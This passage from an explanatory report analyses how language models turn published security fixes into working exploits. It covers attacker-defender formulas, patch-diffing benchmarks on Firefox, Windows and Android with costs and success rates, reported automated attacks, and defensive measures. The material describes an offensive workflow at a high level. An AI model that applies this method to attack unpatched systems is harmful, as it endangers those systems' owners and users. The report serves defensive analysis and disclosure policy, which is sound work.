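In the first column, the defender misses 40 flaws, but the attacker is so weak at exploitation that on average it can use fewer than one of the 40. When *e* rises to 0.5, the attacker has 25 times as many usable flaws, even though neither side's ability to find flaws has changed. To undo this, the defender has to cut the number of unfixed flaws by the same factor, from 40 to fewer than two.

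Fixing flaws faster may not be enough to do that. A flaw counts towards *d* only if the defender finds it and fixes it in time. If the defender's model finds 95% of the flaws and the defender immediately fixes every one it finds, the attacker still has 2.25 usable flaws on average. To reach a *d* of 98.4%, the defender would have to, for example, find 99.2% of the flaws and fix 99.2% of those in time. The flaws that a weaker model misses therefore matter much more once attackers are good at building exploits.

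Even in the first column, defenders are less safe than they look, because an attacker may need only one working flaw. An attacker who has 0.72 working flaws on average has about a 51% chance of having at least one. With an average of 18, the attacker is almost certain to have one. A target that requires a chain of flaws is harder to attack, but an attacker with many flaws can replace one that fails.

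Defenders can also lower *e*. Turning on the standard defences in ExploitGym removed 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits. The same reduction would cut the 18 usable flaws to about five without anyone fixing the flaws themselves, although those defences do little for flaws in websites.

The formula assumes a fixed number of flaws, but developers add new ones as they write code. It also leaves out the help that attackers can get from studying a published fix.

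### When attackers and defenders find the same flaws

The formula multiplies the chances, so it assumes they are independent. A flaw the attacker finds would then be no more likely than any other to be one the defender has already fixed. Real searches overlap more than this. The OpenSSH team reports several cases in which AI tools found a flaw that another researcher later found independently. Garrity lists 18 Glasswing flaws that had patches before Anthropic reported them, and other people were already repairing 104 of OpenAI's 948.

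Overlap between the flaws an attacker finds and those a defender fixes helps the defender much more when the attacker finds few flaws than when the attacker finds nearly all of them. In the example, the attacker finds 90 flaws and the defender fixes 60. If the two sets are independent, 36 of the attacker's flaws remain unfixed, and 18 of those are usable. If all 60 fixes are for flaws the attacker found, 30 remain, and 15 are usable. If the attacker finds only 30 flaws, 12 remain under independence and none under complete overlap.

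The link between *e* and *d* matters more in this example. Suppose the attacker could exploit 50 of the 100 flaws and the defender always fixes 60. A defender who doesn't know which flaws are dangerous leaves the attacker 18 usable ones on average. One who knows exactly which 50 are dangerous can fix them all, plus ten others, and leave the attacker none. But if the 60 fixes include only ten of the dangerous flaws, 40 remain, and the attacker finds about 36 of them.

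Defenders can therefore make up for a large backlog by fixing the right flaws first, but to choose them they need to know what a strong attacker could do. The most direct way to find out is to try to build the exploits with a model as good as the attacker's. A defender with a weaker model can still repair any flaw it understands, and VEX-Bench suggests that it can cheaply rule out many flaws that do not matter. But it is most likely to misjudge the flaws that only a stronger model can exploit, so it may fix those last.

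## When a fix shows attackers where the flaw is

Suppose the photo viewer's developers fix the caption flaw by adding one line that rejects captions of more than 64 characters. Anyone who compares the new version with the old one can see that line and work out that long captions used to overflow their space. An attacker can then skip the search for a flaw and start building an exploit, which will work on every copy that doesn't have the fix yet.

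Security researchers call this patch diffing. The attacker compares two versions of the source code if the software is open-source, or two compiled programs if it is closed. Comparing compiled programs is harder because compiling removes most of the names and comments that explain the code. ExploitBench also gave models the fix, so they were in much the same position as an attacker who reads updates.

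Publishing a fix can raise an attacker's chance of finding the flaw to nearly 100% on computers without the fix. The simple formula for the race between attackers and defenders left this out.

### The interval before installation

It can take months after a fix is published for it to be installed everywhere. The table shows typical times in days, counted from when attackers can first see the fix.

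| | Firefox | Windows | Pixel phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can see the fix | Day 0, in Mozilla's public source code | Day 0, in the compiled update | Day 0, in the public Linux source code |
| Users can get the fix | Day 19 | From day 0, reaching 90% of managed devices by day 7 | Day 181 |
| The fix takes effect | When the user restarts the browser | By day 11, when managed devices must restart | When the user installs the phone's update |

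The Firefox and Windows figures come from *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026). The Windows figures are for devices on Autopatch, a Microsoft update service that is probably faster than most. The Pixel figure comes from *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) and is the median for eight combinations of flaw and phone. Android's kernel is based on Linux, and a Linux fix passes through several intermediate versions before it reaches a phone.

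A computer is exposed from the time an attacker has a working exploit until the owner installs the fix:

exposed time = time until installation − time to build the exploit

Tenable (2026), citing Verizon's annual report on data breaches, gives a median of 43 days to install a fix, up from 32. A computer fixed after 43 days is exposed for 13 days if an exploit takes 30 days to build, and for 42 days if it takes one. Halving the time to install the fix would cut the 42 days to about 20, which is still longer than the 13 days of exposure when exploits took a month.

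Exploits often did take weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), an analysis by the security firm Mandiant, found that 25 of the 60 flaws it studied (42%) first came under attack after the fix. Attackers used 12% of the 60 within a week of the fix and another 15% within a month, which makes 16 flaws exploited within a month and leaves nine that took longer. Xiao and colleagues write that 16 of the 25 took a month or more, which seems to be the opposite of what the analysis shows.

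Attackers were often quick before language models could help them. Information Security Buzz reports that the average time to exploit, as measured by Mandiant, fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. The share of N-days exploited within a month changed much less. According to CPO Magazine, it was 56% in 2023, compared with 16 of 25 (64%) in the earlier analysis.

### Anthropic's test on 39 fixes

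Xiao and colleagues tested how quickly models could turn a fix into an exploit. They used 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine from early 2026. Each model got the changed source code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine with and without the fix. They removed Mozilla's test for each flaw, since the test might have shown how to trigger the flaw. The model first had to crash only the unfixed copy, then use the flaw to read a secret file that JavaScript cannot normally reach.

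The 21 Windows flaws were all in the kernel, and each could let an ordinary user gain full control of the computer. The models got the compiled files from before and after the fix, but no source code. They also got a reconstruction of the old code, a comparison showing which functions had changed, Microsoft's public list of function names, and its short description of each flaw. Each model had three attempts at each flaw.

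| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws triggered, out of 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox flaws exploited | 8 | 2 |
| Windows flaws triggered, out of 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows flaws exploited | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each exploited one Firefox flaw, and only Mythos Preview exploited any in Windows. Opus 4.8 came close on Windows, finding ways to read and write kernel memory and to get past address randomisation, but it could not combine these into a complete attack. Having the fix removed most of the work of finding each flaw, but the models still differed far more at exploiting flaws than at triggering them.

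Mythos Preview's first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. These times would apply to an attacker working on every flaw at once, and they combine the fastest of three attempts to cause a crash with the fastest of three attempts to build an exploit. Xiao and colleagues do not give a dollar cost for Firefox, but each attempt had a limit of three million tokens. For Windows, Mythos Preview triggered its first flaw in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200. Its eight Windows exploits cost another $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

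The first Firefox exploit would have been ready 18 days before the release containing the fix, but this timing is hypothetical because the researchers chose fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. Nobody helped the models during the runs, but people had already picked out the security fixes. An attacker watching Mozilla's source code would have to recognise them among many ordinary changes.

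The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript engine alone, so they did not have to escape the browser's outer sandbox. The Windows exploits ran on a complete copy of Windows Server 2025 and had to get past its kernel defences, apparently including address randomisation, though the study doesn't list them all. Anthropic had also turned off its own safeguards, although The Hacker News' *N-day is Becoming N-Hour. Patching Faster Won't Save You* (2026) wrongly reports that the public models built exploits with them on.

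### CyberBinGym's lower success rates

*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) shows how often strong models still fail when they have only compiled programs. It consists of 100 tasks made from past flaws in 53 open-source projects. In each task, an agent got the program from before and after the fix, with the function names removed and no source code or description of the flaw. It had to produce an input that triggered the flaw only in the old version. Separately, it had to break into a running copy and read a secret file. The developers' safeguards were off.

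| Agent and model | Recovered the flaw | Exploited the program | Difference | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | 68 points | 2.1 hours | $28 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | 79 points | 1.3 hours | $15 |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | 64 points | 5.8 hours | $38 |

Codex did better when it had access to the fixed program. On 20 of the tasks, it recovered 18 flaws and exploited five programs when it had both versions, compared with 11 flaws and two programs when it had only the old version. In four of the 26 successful attacks across all the agents, the agent decided that the repaired flaw was too weak to be useful and found another one to exploit.

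These results are for programs without the usual defences. When Wijayadi and colleagues turned on stack canaries and other standard protections, Codex succeeded on only two of the 20 tasks it had completed before. Chance and technical failures caused some of the drop, but a canary stopped at least one attack.

### How both results can be true

Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the Firefox flaws and 38% of the Windows flaws, about twice Codex's rate on CyberBinGym. A difference in ability probably doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above Mythos Preview on ExploitGym.

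The choice of flaws is a more likely reason. Microsoft had classified all 21 Windows flaws as ways to gain higher privileges, so most were probably exploitable. CyberBinGym's flaws, like many of ExploitGym's, came from random testing and may not all be exploitable. At least one agent exploited the program in 22 of the 100 tasks, and nobody knows how many of the other 78 can be solved.

Anthropic's models also had more help finding the repaired code. The models working on Firefox were given the exact lines that had changed, and those working on Windows had function names. In CyberBinGym, the two versions of a program typically differed by about 1,000 lines of source code across 30 files, so the agent had to find the security fix among many unrelated changes without seeing the source.

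Anthropic counted a success if any of three attempts worked, while CyberBinGym's main results allowed only one attempt. In a separate trial on 20 tasks, Codex exploited about 12% with one attempt and 25% with three.

An attacker who can choose among many fixes can also do a lot of damage with a low success rate. At Codex's average cost, attempting all 100 tasks costs about $2,800, or about $140 for each of the 20 exploits.

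Shehada and Qian's Android study shows how an attacker could choose which publicly fixed flaws to exploit. They began with 10,301 catalogued Linux flaws whose fixes were public. Automatic filters, some using a language model, removed flaws that an ordinary Android app could not reach or that did not corrupt or leak memory. GPT-5.6 Sol then reproduced 38 of the flaws on virtual phones and turned 17 into exploits that gave an app full control of the system. Android's usual defences were on, and a separate program tested each exploit on a fresh virtual phone that the model couldn't inspect.

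Fewer than 0.2% of the original flaws led to an exploit, but the whole process cost only $28,770, an average of $1,692 per exploit. A successful exploit typically took the agent 14.3 hours and cost $321. The agent then adapted some of the exploits to real Pixel phones and succeeded in 12 of 14 trials.

The model could not search the web, but it may have remembered some of these attacks from its training data. People had already published exploits for ten of the 38 flaws, and the model exploited seven of those ten, compared with ten of the other 28. But people may have published exploits for the easier flaws first, which could also explain the difference.

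### How soon real attackers strike

Attackers have begun to automate this work. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that in November Google found an attacker's server running a system called exploit_agent. The system compared popular website software before and after security fixes, wrote attacks, and launched them without human approval at sites that had not installed the fixes. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google did not show that every exploit worked.

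In another case, an attacker began work four days after an August warning about PaperCut, a program that manages printers. According to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window*, the attacker broke into the first victim less than four hours later. The security firm GreyNoise eventually found at least 440 compromised installations.

Website flaws can be even quicker to exploit. In SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, a member of a research team describes using Claude Code, with one human intervention, to build a working attack on Drupal, a content management system, 51 minutes after its developers published a fix. Attackers reportedly tried to use the php2shell flaws 19 minutes after the flaws were disclosed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026).

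These cases show what is possible, but not how soon attackers usually strike. VulnCheck's median time from publication to first known attack fell from 120 days to 80. The 80-day median covers only the 495 flaws that attackers were first known to use in the first half of 2026, and leaves out most published flaws because they have no known attacks. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, mistakenly writes that half of all flaws now come under attack within 80 days.

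According to Garrity, attackers first used 23% of those 495 flaws on or before the day of publication, 15% in the following month, 32% later in the first year and 30% more than a year after publication. For the 379 flaws that attackers first used after publication day, the median time from publication to first use is longer than 80 days.

The fall to 80 days could mean that AI is speeding up attacks, but attackers may also have changed which flaws they use. Website software made up a larger share of the exploited flaws than in the past. The figure measures the time from a flaw's public catalogue entry, which may come after its fix, until someone notices an attack, not how long anyone took to build the exploit.

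Other counts give very different results because they cover different flaws. Rapid7 reports a median of five days, down from 8.5, for flaws on the US government's list of those known to have been exploited. Google Cloud estimates an average of minus seven days, which is negative because it includes flaws that attackers used before a fix existed. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) cites an average of under 20 hours from the Zero Day Clock website, but warns that the figure may not be relevant. None of these figures measures how long an ordinary user has to install an ordinary fix.

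### Ways to shorten the exposure

Automatic updates help most once a fix is ready to install. Firefox downloads its updates in the background, so the user only has to restart it. But automatic updates don't shorten the 19 days when the fix is visible in the source code but not yet in a release. Some equipment, such as medical devices and factory controllers, can be updated only at fixed times, and companies often test an update first in case it breaks something they depend on. According to The Hacker News, organisations fully patched only 26% of known exploited flaws, and even the best performers fixed 30% to 40% within a week.

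Developers can also release fixes sooner. Mozilla now publishes Firefox's small updates about once a week instead of once a month. If fixes are equally likely to be ready on any day, this cuts the average wait for a release from about 15 days to three or four. An attacker who needs an hour still has time to strike, but has far fewer days to do it. Android has more room to improve, since Linux fixes took 181 days to reach Pixel phones.

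Another proposal, to release the fix first and explain the flaw later, seems to give little protection once attackers have the fix. When Wijayadi and colleagues gave agents a description of the flaw on 50 tasks, Codex exploited 10 programs, compared with 12 without the descriptions, and Kimi K3 exploited one, compared with none. Anthropic's models also managed without Mozilla's explanation when working on Firefox. Developers would probably gain more by keeping the changed code private until users can install the fix, but this is difficult for projects that review their code in public.

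Saying too little can also leave defenders unaware that a fix is urgent. Only three of the 17 flaws that Shehada and Qian exploited appeared in Android's security bulletins. As a compromise, Drupal announced in advance that an important fix was coming so that administrators could prepare, but the researchers who built an exploit in 51 minutes used the same notice to prepare their attack.

While an organisation tests a fix, it can reduce the risk by restricting access to the vulnerable part of a program, turning off a feature or blocking certain requests with a firewall. A firewall stopped at least one of the PaperCut attacks. But a firewall rule that catches one request may miss another, so the organisation needs to test the rule against variations of the attack. A firewall also can't protect a phone from a malicious app that is already on it.

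Always-on defences do not depend on a warning. CyberBinGym suggests that they can stop many attacks, but they did not prevent the 17 Android exploits. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving important programs to languages such as Rust that prevent most memory errors. This would leave fewer flaws to fix, but rewriting old software takes a long time.

### When a weaker defender helps a stronger attacker

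Whether publishing a fix helps the attacker depends on what the attacker already knew. Let *q* be the chance that the attacker has already found the flaw, *u* the share of computers without the fix, and *e* the chance that the attacker can exploit the flaw. Before publication, the average share of computers open to attack is *q* × *e*. After publication, it is *u* × *e*, assuming that the attacker reads the fix and has had time to build an exploit. Publication leaves more computers open to attack for as long as

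u > q

In this invented example, each attacker has a 20% chance of already knowing about the flaw. The stronger attacker can exploit 50% of flaws, and the weaker one 2%.

| Computers without the fix | Stronger attacker, before → after publication | Weaker attacker, before → after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% → 50% | 0.4% → 2% |
| 50% | 10% → 25% | 0.4% → 1% |
| 20% | 10% → 10% | 0.4% → 0.4% |
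| 5% | 10% → 2.5% | 0.4% → 0.1% |

Publishing the fix makes things worse on average until 80% of computers have it, and better after that. The temporary harm is 25 times as large with the stronger attacker. If that attacker already had a 90% chance of knowing the flaw, publishing the fix would start to help once 10% of computers had it.

Keeping the flaw secret and unfixed is also unsafe, because every computer running the software stays vulnerable and *q* rises as more people search the same code with better models.

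A weaker defender that cannot build an exploit may describe the fix as minor, and users may then put off installing it. Skilled human experts can also underestimate a flaw. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

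A weaker defender's finding therefore helps a stronger attacker when the attacker did not know about the flaw and can exploit it before most users install the fix. Attackers cannot study a fix that a company makes on its own servers before anyone outside can see the change. But if a Linux developer publishes a fix that takes six months to reach phones, a capable attacker may have nearly all of that time to exploit the flaw.
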